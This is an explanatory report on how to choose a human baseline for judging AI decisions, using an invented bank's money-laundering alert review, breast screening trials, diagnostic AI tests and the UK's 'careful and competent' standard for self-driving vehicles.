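# Choosing a human baseline for judging AI decisions in compliance and other high-stakes work

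## What a human baseline is and how it changes the verdict

An organisation that wants an AI system to take over decisions from people, such as sorting a bank's money-laundering alerts or reading a hospital's X-rays, has to decide how well the system must perform before the switch is acceptable. According to Kahn (2025), in *Companies want AI to be better than the average human*, most companies want the system to do the job at least as well as people do. That level of human performance, whether measured or prescribed by a rule, is the human baseline. It depends on people's skill, the time they have and whether a colleague checks their work, so a system can beat one human baseline and fall well short of another.

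Automated rules watch a bank's transactions and raise alerts, and investigators then decide which alerts are real. For each real one they must file a suspicious activity report, as *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) describes. In 2026 the UK's Starling Bank gave this work to an AI agent that investigates an alert, writes the audit trail and reaches a decision within 17 seconds. According to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026), the bank has not made public how far people review the agent's decisions, how many alerts there are, or what the false-positive rates were before the agent. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it decides better or worse than the investigators did.

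It is also unclear whether matching past performance would be enough. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator, fined Starling about EUR 34 million over weaknesses in its financial crime controls between 2019 and 2023. The fine concerned sanctions screening and the accounts the bank opened for risky customers, so it isn't direct evidence of how analysts handled alerts. Still, given that record, a promise to do as well as before would hardly be reassuring.

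### One invented bank

Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 200 are suspicious and 9,800 are harmless. The prevalence, or share of cases that need action, is then 2%. These figures and all the results below are invented, but the prevalence is realistic, since over 98% of money-laundering alarms can be false, according to *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022). To score anybody, the bank also needs a reference answer for each alert, meaning the decision it treats as correct. This example assumes for now that the bank has these answers, which is generous because money laundering has no direct victims and can go undetected for a long time.

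The miss rate is the share of cases needing action that a reviewer lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer flags. The bank tests its AI system and three human alternatives on the same alerts.

| Who decides | Suspicious alerts caught (of 200) | Miss rate | False alarms (of 9,800) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 170 | 15% | 490 | 5% |
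| Average reviewer, normal workload | 150 | 25% | 980 | 10% |
| Senior specialist, ample time | 186 | 7% | 294 | 3% |
| Existing two-stage process | 164 | 18% | 392 | 4% |

The AI easily passes if the baseline is the average reviewer, since it catches 20 more suspicious alerts and raises half as many false alarms. It fails on both counts against the senior specialist, missing 16 suspicious alerts that she would have caught and flagging 196 more harmless ones.

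Compared with the bank's existing process, including its checks and delays, the AI catches 6 more suspicious alerts and raises 98 more false alarms, or about 16 extra false alarms for each extra catch. Whether that makes the AI better depends on the bank's own judgement. A bank that considers one missed laundering case worse than 16 needless investigations should prefer the AI, but a bank whose investigators already have a backlog might reasonably refuse it. The AI's decision on each alert is the same in all these comparisons.

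The bank may be able to resolve the mixed result by changing how readily the AI flags cases. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) explain in *Selecting a classification performance measure* that a classification method gives each case a score and flags the cases whose score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms, so 170 catches with 490 false alarms is the result at only one possible setting. The bank could raise the threshold until the AI produced 392 false alarms, the same number as the existing process, and then count the catches. If the count stayed above 164, the AI would be the better choice however the bank weighed misses against false alarms. This works only if the system produces a usable score, and an agent that returns just a decision and a written reason may not.

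Confusing the industry's "false-positive rate" with the false alarm rate in the table can make any such comparison misleading. People in the industry often use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that turn out to be harmless, which measures the rules that raise the alerts. In that sense, *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* cites rates of 95–98%, and The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) quotes an industry estimate of 90–95%. The false alarm rate in the table is the share of harmless alerts that a reviewer wrongly flags, so it measures the reviewer. The invented bank has a "false-positive rate" of 98% in the industry's sense, while its average reviewer has a false alarm rate of 10%.

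### Why accuracy misleads when real cases are rare

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can be misleading when most alerts are harmless. Of the 10,000 alerts, the AI gets 94.8% right, the average reviewer 89.7%, the senior specialist 96.9% and the existing process 95.7%. A program that cleared every alert without looking at it would get 98% right, because 9,800 of the alerts are harmless, but it would miss the other 200.

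The harmless cases are so numerous that they almost entirely determine the accuracy score. Statisticians have pointed this out for a long time, yet Hand and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which about 97% of the reported performance results were error rates, which are just 100% minus accuracy. Accuracy can also mislead when the harmful cases are the majority. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator that is now under review, gives the example of an inbox in which 90% of the mail is spam. A filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate, but it blocks every genuine message.

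Balanced accuracy, a common fix, averages the share of suspicious cases caught and the share of harmless cases cleared, so the program that clears everything drops to 50%. On this measure the AI scores 90% and the existing process 89%, whereas plain accuracy put the existing process ahead. These numbers are invented, but Hand and colleagues found similar reversals in real data. They ranked four classification methods on two data sets by ten measures, and the order could change radically with the measure.

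Even balanced accuracy may flatter a system when real cases are rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which deals with software for spotting early cancerous changes in the gullet, gives the reason: a low false alarm rate still produces a prohibitive number of false alarms when nearly every case is harmless. The figure that reveals this burden is precision, the share of flagged cases that really need action. If p is the prevalence, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

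precision = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

About 26% of the AI's flags are correct (0.017 / (0.017 + 0.049)), so roughly three of every four alerts it flags are harmless. The figure is 13% for the average reviewer, 29% for the existing process and 39% for the senior specialist. Hand and colleagues give a more extreme example, a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of frauds and 99% of legitimate payments. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, 91% of the payments it flags are legitimate.

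Precision changes with prevalence even if the reviewer does not change. At a prevalence of 1%, the AI's precision would fall to about 15%, but on a test set in which half the cases were suspicious, it would be 94%. A vendor who quotes precision from such a set tells the bank very little about the precision to expect on its own alerts. It is safer to report the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately, state the prevalence, and test people and the AI on the same mix of cases.

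### Why people want a human comparison

Hand and colleagues observe that in most real applications the available information does not separate the classes completely, so some errors will remain whoever decides. The ICO accordingly does not ask for AI systems to be 100% accurate. Since some errors are certain, the useful question is whether there would be more of them, or worse ones, without the system.

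Collins points out in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* that researchers who test AI compare it with how people really perform, while people who debate whether AI should replace a doctor picture an excellent doctor. *Stop Comparing AI to Humans Who Do Not Exist, or Nirvana Fallacy* (2026) calls this error the nirvana fallacy, which means rejecting a real option because it falls short of an ideal one.

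*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) surveyed staff in a Copenhagen hospital's radiology department about how often people and AI may err when they report on knee osteoarthritis. On average, the 44 respondents in the analysis accepted an error rate of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI. Earlier research had measured error rates, judged against experts, of 10–14% for human readers on a simple yes-or-no version of the task, and 13% for the department's own algorithm. Both the algorithm and the human readers would therefore fail the standard that staff set for AI. The poll was informal and anonymous, included secretaries, and took place at a single hospital with an unusual amount of AI training, so the exact gap means little. The direction is still plausible, since women interviewed about breast screening in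 the Swedish study *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* also forgave radiologists more readily than machines.

Some of this strictness is reasonable. Two of the Swedish participants remarked that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited harm, while a flaw in an AI system recurs everywhere the system runs.

McNeilly, in *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect*, proposes judging AI against the "best available human option", meaning the realistic substitute given the time, money and expertise at hand. In a dispute among homeowners over the cost of repaving a road, he asked an AI because a lawyer's advice would have cost about as much as the paving. He exempts air safety, nuclear power, certain medical procedures and criminal sentencing, where he thinks the stakes demand layers of checks. Comparing AI with a top expert isn't always idealistic,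 either. The invented bank's senior specialist is a real person with a measurable miss rate, so if the bank could send her the most dangerous alerts, it would commit no fallacy by asking the AI to match her on those.

### Why a human comparison should not be the only test

Reuters has committed to using an AI tool in news production only if the tool's average error rate is lower than that of people doing the same task, and on that basis it now translates stories automatically. Kahn compares this rule with an experiment at the oil company BP, which gave a language model the exam that its safety engineers must pass. The model scored 92%, above the average human grade. BP's team was still not confident enough to deploy it, because they could not tell why it had missed the other 8% or how often people would have missed the same questions. An average can hide the errors that matter most. For the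 bank, missing 30 alerts about small sums is much less serious than missing 30 that include the one terrorist financier.

An AI can also beat a human baseline and still perform unacceptably. The bank's AI beats the average reviewer but still lets 15% of suspicious alerts through, and beating the reviewer doesn't make that rate tolerable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore pairs the comparison with a fixed limit. In its example, an AI that helps to evaluate tenders disagreed with a human reviewer in 2.8% of cases, while two human reviewers disagreed in 3.0%. The AI's disagreement rate also had to stay under 5%. If two human reviewers had disagreed in 12% of cases, an AI that disagreed with a reviewer in 11% would have passed the comparison but exceeded the limit. Both tests measure consistency, so they don't detect cases where two reviewers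 agree on a wrong answer.

Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *MBABench-2.0*, go further and reject a human baseline altogether for their benchmark of 101 financial spreadsheet tasks. They define a pass by what the work requires. They argue that a human pass rate would depend on the modellers' experience, the time allowed and whether anyone reviews the work before grading, and that there is no natural choice for any of these. The argument is strong, because the bank's average reviewer, senior specialist and two-stage process differ in just these respects. But without a human baseline, readers who learn that the best agent passes 16% of the tasks cannot tell whether finance staff under an ordinary deadline would pass 80% or 10%. Expert model solutions show that the standard is attainable, but not that people usually attain it.

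Another objection is that comparing AI alone with people may be the wrong comparison. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) accepts tests of AI alone but argues that they answer a different question from tests of people working with AI, and that researchers often treat the first question as the only one worth asking. For example, the banking software company FIS sells an investigation agent that cannot close a case unless an analyst confirms it. For a bank that buys it, the agent's own error rate matters less than the error rate of the analyst and agent together. Performance can also worsen after launch. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports research in which people who had come to rely on direct answers from a system became worse at noticing even its obvious errors. Spatola's larger point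 is that an official may remain responsible on paper for a decision she merely approved, and error rates don't measure this loss of accountability.

An organisation still needs to choose a human baseline. It should first decide whose performance counts (the average reviewer, the existing process, a careful and competent professional or the best available human) and find out whether a regulator has already set a human standard for the task. Next it needs a reference answer for each case, because it can't calculate the human or AI error rate without one. It should then measure how well people do the job, and after that set the non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that everyone agrees in advance to accept, and plan a test big enough to detect it. The organisation can then compare people alone, AI alone and people using AI, compare its results with published evidence on compliance review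 and on approving the actions of AI agents, and look for errors that the averages hide.

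## Choosing whose performance the AI is compared with

The invented bank's AI passed or failed depending on whose performance it was compared with, and the bank could use more comparisons than the three in its table.

### The candidates

The existing process is the way an organisation makes its decisions now, including the people, checks, tools and delays involved. Comparing the AI with it shows what the organisation would gain or lose by switching. This comparison sets a high standard for the AI when a second person catches the first person's mistakes, but a misleadingly low one when the process is weak.

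The average practitioner is simpler to measure, usually as the mean score of people working alone. This baseline favours the AI wherever colleagues check each other's work, and it hides how much people differ. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an AI system that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. A clinic whose own radiologists belong to the other 39% would not improve its accuracy by replacing them with the system, and might reduce it.

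The careful and competent standard describes how a professional ought to perform: she follows the procedure, takes the time it needs and notices what a trained person should notice. UK law uses a version of it for self-driving vehicles. It favours the people affected by the decisions, since it does not drop when staff become careless or overworked. The difficulty is turning it into a number. The bank might take reviewers who hold the required qualification, give them the time the written procedure prescribes, check that they followed each step, and use their miss rate. That rate does not describe the current service, so an AI that misses slightly more may still do much better than the people who handle the alerts on an ordinary day.

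A baseline taken from the best expert, or from a panel, measures how good the decisions could be. It favours the existing staff, and it misleads when no customer or patient would get that expert's attention. The baseline also depends heavily on how the scores are combined. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology skills that bear on biosecurity, uses the mean score of its experts. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in AI research, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt. If each expert succeeds 60% of the time, the mean is 60%, but the best of two independent attempts succeeds 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²) and the best of three 94%. A best-attempt baseline therefore rises with the number of people hired, even if their skill stays the same. Different experts can produce the best attempt on different tasks, so this baseline may not describe any real person.

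Another candidate is the idealised person of the nirvana fallacy, whom McNeilly describes as an expert with unlimited time, perfect information and no competing demands. Nobody can measure such a person, so in practice the baseline becomes a perfect score. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts the human score at 100% for household tasks and simulated office work because people routinely do such tasks. But people who can do a task still get it wrong sometimes, so an AI that scored 95% might be ahead of them. This baseline favours people who want to keep things as they are. It has some use as a design target. The nearest thing a bank could measure is a rested reviewer at the start of her shift.

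Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, proposed comparing AI with the best available human in One Useful Thing's *The Best Available Human Standard*, written when GPT-4 was the strongest public model. He asks whether the best AI available at a given moment and place would solve a problem better than the best human "actually able to help". His examples are would-be founders who have no experienced co-founder and managers who have no coach, and even there he admits to having only hints that AI passes the test. In education, health care and mental health, he thought that the systems of the time could not yet work well or safely, although for many people "the Best Available Human is nobody". The standard favours AI wherever help is scarce, which is reasonable if the scarcity is real. It is misleading when the organisation controls the scarcity, since a bank that dismisses its senior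 specialists lowers its own baseline. The standard also requires the best available AI, so the seller of a mediocre product can't use it as an argument.

If staff already use an AI tool, comparing the new AI with them shows what further automation would add. The baseline is demanding if the tool helps them, but if they mostly accept whatever it suggests, the new AI is being compared with little more than the old one. *TasteVal* let its experts work with an AI coding model but not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The combination of people and AI can also be tested in its own right. Kulveit and colleagues would reserve full tests with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment.

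The last candidate is no review at all, which has a miss rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 0%. It is the right comparison for cases that nobody would otherwise examine, but it makes almost any AI look useful. Suppose the invented bank runs its AI over 100,000 transactions that raised no alert, 40 of them suspicious, and the AI keeps its miss rate of 15% and its false alarm rate of 5%. It catches 34 suspicious transactions and raises 4,998 false alarms, or 147 for each catch. The bank is better off only if it has enough staff to review them without neglecting the ordinary alerts.

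### Matching the baseline to the purpose

The baseline should depend on the decision the comparison supports. An organisation that wants to replace staff should compare the AI with the existing process, including all its checks. A body that licenses a system should compare it with a careful and competent professional, and a company that claims its AI has expert ability should test it against experts using their usual tools.

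The first match is needed because the organisation is giving up a process, and a single person's score can be far from what that process achieves, as in NHS breast screening. Two readers look at each mammogram, and a further review, called arbitration, settles their disagreements (some centres also send every proposed recall to arbitration). *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's AI system with the first reader alone. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used the same version of the system in place of the second reader, with pairs of human readers arbitrating. Both studies count cancers that came to light up to 39 months after screening, many of which no reader could have been expected to see, so the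 shares of cancers detected are all low.

| Study | Comparison | Cancers caught: people only | Cancers caught: with AI | False alarm rate: people only | False alarm rate: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | First reader against AI alone | 43.7% | 54.1% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Warren and colleagues | Two readers against one reader and AI, before arbitration | 55.7% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 11.8% |
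| Warren and colleagues | The same, after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

A hospital that had seen only the comparison with the first reader would expect to catch about ten more cancers in every hundred. After arbitration the gain was 1.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.7 to 3.2, so there may have been no gain. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI on its own also caught more cancers than the human readers' final consensus, but arbitrators overruled it on 93 cancers that it had correctly flagged. The arbitrators had some reason to do so, because the AI had not marked the right place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers could check the location. Using the AI still reduced workload, with 46% fewer screen readings, although arbitrations rose by 53%.

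Much of the earlier research addressed the easier question of whether AI can equal a single radiologist. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, the finding that it can came mainly from test sets with extra cancers added or from clinics where one person reads each image.

The existing process is a poor baseline for the AI when that process won't last. Warren and colleagues report that the UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs and that the shortfall is forecast to reach 40% by 2028. If a clinic can no longer find a second reader, comparing the AI with the best available human is fairer than comparing it with two readers. The existing process is also a poor baseline for an organisation with a record of weak controls like Starling's. That organisation should also require the AI to meet the careful and competent standard as a minimum.

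Licensing is different because the licensing body doesn't know what process each buyer has, so it has no single process to compare the AI with. Using the average practitioner as the baseline would build the profession's present bad habits into the licence. A careful and competent professional is a better baseline, because that is the standard a patient or customer is entitled to expect, whoever provides the service. The comparison fails if the licensing body gives the AI the same test it sets for people. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft's announcement of a diagnostic system, note that generative AI took only three years to reach near-perfect scores on the US medical licensing exam, which relies mainly on multiple-choice questions and so rewards memorisation. A human candidate also goes through years of supervised training, which the exam doesn't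 measure, so passing the exam doesn't show that an AI has the skills taught in that training.

For claims of expert ability, the usual tools matter because specialists use books, searches and colleagues to reach good answers. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into exercises. A doctor or an AI starts with a short summary of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. In its most accurate setting, Microsoft's system was right in 85.5% of cases, while 21 doctors averaged 19.9% and the best reached 41%.

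The doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, but 17 were primary care physicians and the other four were hospital generalists. They could not use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, and they spent about 12 minutes on each case. The AI imitated a panel of five doctors with different roles. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that these conditions remove the complexity of real practice. Nori and colleagues concede that generalists might refer such cases to specialists, and they ask whether a hospital team would be a better comparison. The result is good evidence that the AI does better than an unaided generalist on rare, hard cases, but it doesn't show whether the AI does better than a hospital.

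Allowing the usual tools has its own problems, though. The cases were available online, so a doctor with a search engine could have looked up the answer, which was one reason for the ban. Unpublished cases would have avoided this. Doctors also increasingly use AI chatbots, and a test that allowed chatbots would partly compare AI with AI. *ABC-Bench* barred its experts from using AI for this kind of test, then checked screenshots of their work and compared their answers with answers from AI models. A ban like this suits a test of what experts can do unaided, but a test of whether a hospital needs its experts should let them work as they normally do.

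### Why "human-level" needs a named population

A claim that a system is "human-level" can't be checked until someone specifies which people it is being compared with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "at the level of a human" has no fixed reference point in definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. The same problem arises with a single task, since reviewing a money-laundering alert is routine for a trained analyst and nearly impossible for most other adults.

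In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The adults would get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and the researchers would report what share of them the AI outperforms. This is a sensible way to track general mental abilities such as memory or reasoning, but it would be a poor way to choose an alert reviewer. Suppose one adult in a thousand has trained for the work, and every one of them does it better than everyone else. An AI at the 99th percentile of adults would outperform 990 of the thousand but might still be worse than every trained analyst. Burnell and colleagues insist that anyone who deploys a system must also test it on the actual work.

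Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to use the world's population as the reference. On the scale they start from, 10–100% of people can do a task below level 1, 1–10% can do a task between levels 1 and 2, and the share falls tenfold with each further level. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they ask language models to estimate the world's success rate from the results of groups that have been tested.

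To check the method, the researchers had the models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. The average error was 3–4 percentage points on a set of reasoning puzzles, but 12–16 points on international school tests in mathematics and science. On the school tests, the models' estimates also correlated less closely with the true results (about 0.5–0.7) than the subgroups' unadjusted scores did (about 0.83), so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse.

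Even a perfect scale of this kind would tell the bank little about how well its own analysts review alerts. Few people in the world could do that work, so a high level on the scale would show that the skill is rare. A sample of professionals shows how well analysts perform if the researchers describe the sample well. *ABC-Bench*, for instance, required participants to have a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work, and two years of Python programming, and its staff checked their résumés.

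### Who chooses the baseline, and when

The people who know most about a system often gain from a weak baseline. A vendor sells more if its product beats the comparison, and a manager who has promised savings needs the project to pass. Microsoft built the diagnostic system, devised the test and set the conditions for the doctors, and its announcement led with a success rate more than four times that of "experienced physicians". Further down, it disclosed the restrictions placed on the doctors and explained them as a fair test of "raw human performance". Staff whose jobs are at stake have the opposite interest, and may well prefer a baseline set by the best expert or an idealised person.

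The manager who runs the work is the natural person to propose the baseline because she knows how the process works. Someone who gains nothing from the result should approve it, such as a risk or model validation team that doesn't report to her. In screening, the UK National Screening Committee, a public adviser, has taken this role. Its *More work to do before we know if AI is safe* (2021) reports that a review the committee commissioned found people still better than the technology at spotting possible cancers. Reuters' *Radiologists outperform current AI systems for screening mammography image analysis* reports that five smaller studies in the review all favoured AI over a single radiologist, but that larger studies had not replicated their results. Almost half of the 1,086 women in those five studies had cancer, a far higher share than in any screening clinic. The 2026 trials of Google's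 system suggest that the technology has improved since 2021, but an independent sponsor is still an advantage.

The organisation should also fix the baseline before anyone sees the results, so that the project team can't pick whichever one the AI happened to beat. Google made the screening system and its employees co-wrote both 2026 studies. The researchers set the main comparison and the acceptable shortfall in advance, which limits the influence of Google's interest in the results but doesn't remove it. Kelly and colleagues chose the first reader as their main comparison, and a single reader is much easier to beat than two readers with arbitration. Fixing the baseline early prevents a later switch, but it takes an independent approver to object that the baseline was too easy from the start.

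### The baseline statement

One paragraph is enough to record the choice of baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires reports to state how many people were in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and, for experts, their specific field. A bank needs to add the purpose of the comparison, the cases, the checks, tools and time that people have, and whether the score is for individuals or for the process. It should also record who proposed and approved the baseline, and when.

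The description of the human side can be plain. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* describes its comparator in one sentence as two radiologists who read each mammogram independently and a third who settles any disagreement. The invented bank's statement might read as follows.

> The AI system would take over both stages of the bank's review of money-laundering alerts, so the bank will compare it with the whole existing process. One of 40 analysts, each with the bank's certificate and at least six months in the job, first decides whether an alert is suspicious. One of eight senior analysts then checks every alert judged suspicious and half of the rest. Analysts use the customer file, transaction records and web search, but no generative AI, and each handles about 30 alerts a day. The bank will randomly sample 10,000 alerts from the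 first half of 2026 and score the process's final decisions rather than average the scores of individual analysts. Three specialists who have seen neither the AI's decisions nor the analysts' will supply the reference answers. The bank will report the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately. For alerts linked to terrorist financing, it will also compare the AI with its senior specialists, who will have ample time. The head of alert review proposed this baseline, and the model validation team, which does not report to her, approved it on 1 September 2026, before anyone had run the AI on these alerts. If staffing, tools or rules change, the bank will measure the process again.

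The bank scores final decisions, so the project team can't cite the AI's performance against the average reviewer, the comparison that makes the AI look best. The sentence about generative AI matters because the analysts may well be using generative tools within a year, and the baseline would then describe a way of working the bank no longer used.

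## The human standards that regulators have set

No regulator had told the invented bank which people to compare its AI with, so the bank chose for itself. Makers of self-driving vehicles have less freedom, because British law and a new UN regulation both use a careful and competent human driver as the standard. The British government has spent years working out how to check whether a vehicle meets it. Regulators of medical devices, banks and online platforms have mostly avoided naming a human standard, though some require a trial or a person's involvement in the decision.

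### How Britain arrived at "careful and competent"

The phrase comes from the criminal law on driving. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, careless driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous driving falls far below it. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, considered the phrase for automated vehicles in a four-year review. According to a consultation paper, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), they proposed three possible standards:

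- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- overall, safer than the average human driver

The average-driver standard is the easiest to meet, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A vehicle could meet it and still be more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver. The fault-accident standard is stricter, but it counts only crashes that are the vehicle's fault. A vehicle might meet it while doing nothing to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes, many of which a good driver avoids.

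Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use. The commissions' joint report of January 2022 therefore left the choice to the government and recommended that the Secretary of State for Transport publish a safety standard. Later that year the government proposed "competent and careful" as the standard. Of those who responded, 56% were in favour and 39% against. Some respondents feared that automated vehicles could not reach the proposed level, so not all of the 39% wanted a stricter one. Others feared that reaching it would not reduce collisions.

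The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than without them.

These two aims use different baselines. Comparing the vehicle with careful and competent drivers holds it to a prescribed standard, while comparing it with what would otherwise happen is closer to measuring it against the existing process. The department expects vehicles that meet the prescribed standard to make the roads safer too, because some of the drivers they replace are careless or impaired. That is likely if the vehicles do replace such drivers, but less certain if people use them for journeys they would have made by train or not made at all.

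### The draft standard of June 2026

The department published its draft statement on 17 June 2026. Although the Act allows a higher standard, the draft sets a level "equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers" and calls this a minimum.

The department argued that nobody had defined a higher standard or shown how to measure one. When it asked what better-than-careful driving would look like, many of the behaviours people described also fitted careful and competent driving. A higher standard would add to the international requirements, which could slow authorisation and delay any safety benefit.

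The argument about delay is serious, because if the vehicles are as safe as careful drivers and replace worse drivers, each year of waiting allows some avoidable crashes. The argument about definition is weaker, because the department admits that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either. It solved that problem by listing behaviours, and it could have tried the same for a higher standard. Respondents had suggested, for example, earlier detection of hazards and a reaction time shorter than the 1.6 seconds they said courts consider reasonable for a person.

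The listed behaviours became ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide for road users
2. stay under control
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly the most vulnerable
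8. respond safely to the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. suit the territory where it operates

Examiners can look for behaviours like these in simulation, on a test track and on real roads before the vehicle has a crash record. The department assumes that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a group, be as safe as those drivers. But as with the medical licensing exam, a test that works for people is weaker evidence about a machine, which might keep its distance and brake smoothly in every test and then fail in a rare situation that no examiner tried. Some respondents also warned that automated vehicles vary less than people do, so they might be consistently wrong in certain situations.

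The department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it. Few self-driving vehicles operate in Britain, so for some years there will not be enough data to tell whether they meet it. Risk varies with the type of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions, which makes local comparisons unreliable. Collision statistics also arrive too late for a decision that the Secretary of State must make before the vehicles are on the road. The department will instead measure outcomes after authorisation, when the Act requires it to monitor the vehicles and report every year.

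Principle 10 contains the draft's most exact instruction about the baseline. Anyone who compares the vehicle with human drivers to support a case for safety should use data that comes from comparable locations and circumstances and represents drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, not distracted and obeying the traffic rules. Ordinary crash statistics also include drivers who are impaired, distracted or breaking the rules, so they can't provide this baseline without adjustment.

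### What the crash figures can support

The consultation relied on American evidence about Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Waymo's own peer-reviewed research covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It reports 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. It also reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than among drivers overall.

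The differences are large, and the insurance study is useful because it measures safety in another way. However, Waymo did the first study and supplied data for the second. The department cautions that the findings come from one operator, so other companies' vehicles, or future services in Britain, may do better or worse. The mileage in the first study ends 17 months before the consultation opened, and the software and the places where it drives may have changed since.

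The choice of baseline matters even more here. The human drivers in these comparisons include the impaired and the distracted. An 85% reduction leaves Waymo's vehicles with 15% of the average rate of serious crashes. If careful and competent drivers have half the average rate, the vehicles have 70% fewer serious crashes than those drivers (1 − 0.15/0.5), but if they have a tenth of the average rate, the vehicles have 50% more. The figures support the consultation's claim that the vehicles beat the average driver, but the consultation gives no crash rate for careful and competent drivers, so the figures can't show whether the vehicles beat the legal standard, or by how much. A manufacturer that applied for authorisation with the same American comparison would probably fall short of principle 10.

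The department notes that one operator also compares its system with an "ideal human driver" who never gets tired or distracted. This comparison is closer to the legal standard, but the driver is hypothetical, so the result depends on how the operator thinks such a driver would react.

In comments on draft EU criteria for automated driving, the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, objects to using decades-old national accident data to decide what is acceptable for something as specific as automated parking. It wants the criteria to use recent data for the place and service in question, and to require a higher level of safety than those data show.

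### Objections, and what the public understood

On the same day as the consultation, the department published a summary, also called *Automated vehicles* (2026), of the 80 responses to its 2025 call for evidence. Sixty-five came from organisations, including insurers, road safety groups and vehicle developers, but none came from a disability group or academia.

Some respondents thought the standard was too low. They said it implied that the government accepted the current number of deaths and serious injuries, and that it ignored machines' ability to detect more than people and not lose attention. Some doubted that the public would accept vehicles only as safe as good drivers. Others thought "careful and competent" was impossible to define, and a few pointed out that the case law on careless and dangerous driving sets no absolute standard either. Some argued against a higher standard because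 developers might face longer checks and higher costs, and very cautious vehicles could irritate the people driving around them. One suggestion was to regulate using engineering evidence before launch and to compare the vehicles with people only afterwards, when there is enough data.

The objection that the standard is too low depends partly on what people think the standard means. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a village in Norfolk. Each place had one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers. Participants discussed road safety, questioned an expert and judged driving scenarios, and they completed a survey before and after.

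In the first survey, 37.9% called "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles, and in the second 72.6% did. The share who were unsure fell from 44.8% to 16.7%. The researchers warn that the participants don't represent the country. They say a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above average driving seems to have persuaded people. Participants accepted the benchmark only when they understood it this way, so the second survey shows support for a demanding standard more clearly than support for the phrase "careful and competent".

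Even after discussion, people disagreed about how demanding the standard was. Some thought careful and competent drivers were the best 5%, while one participant thought they were half of all drivers. The researchers recommended criteria that equate the benchmark with "only the standard of the very best drivers". The department describes it as higher than an average that includes impaired, distracted and intoxicated people, which a driver can easily exceed without being among the very best. If the public hears "the very best" and the government authorises vehicles that drive like an ordinary sober person, people may feel misled after the first serious crash.

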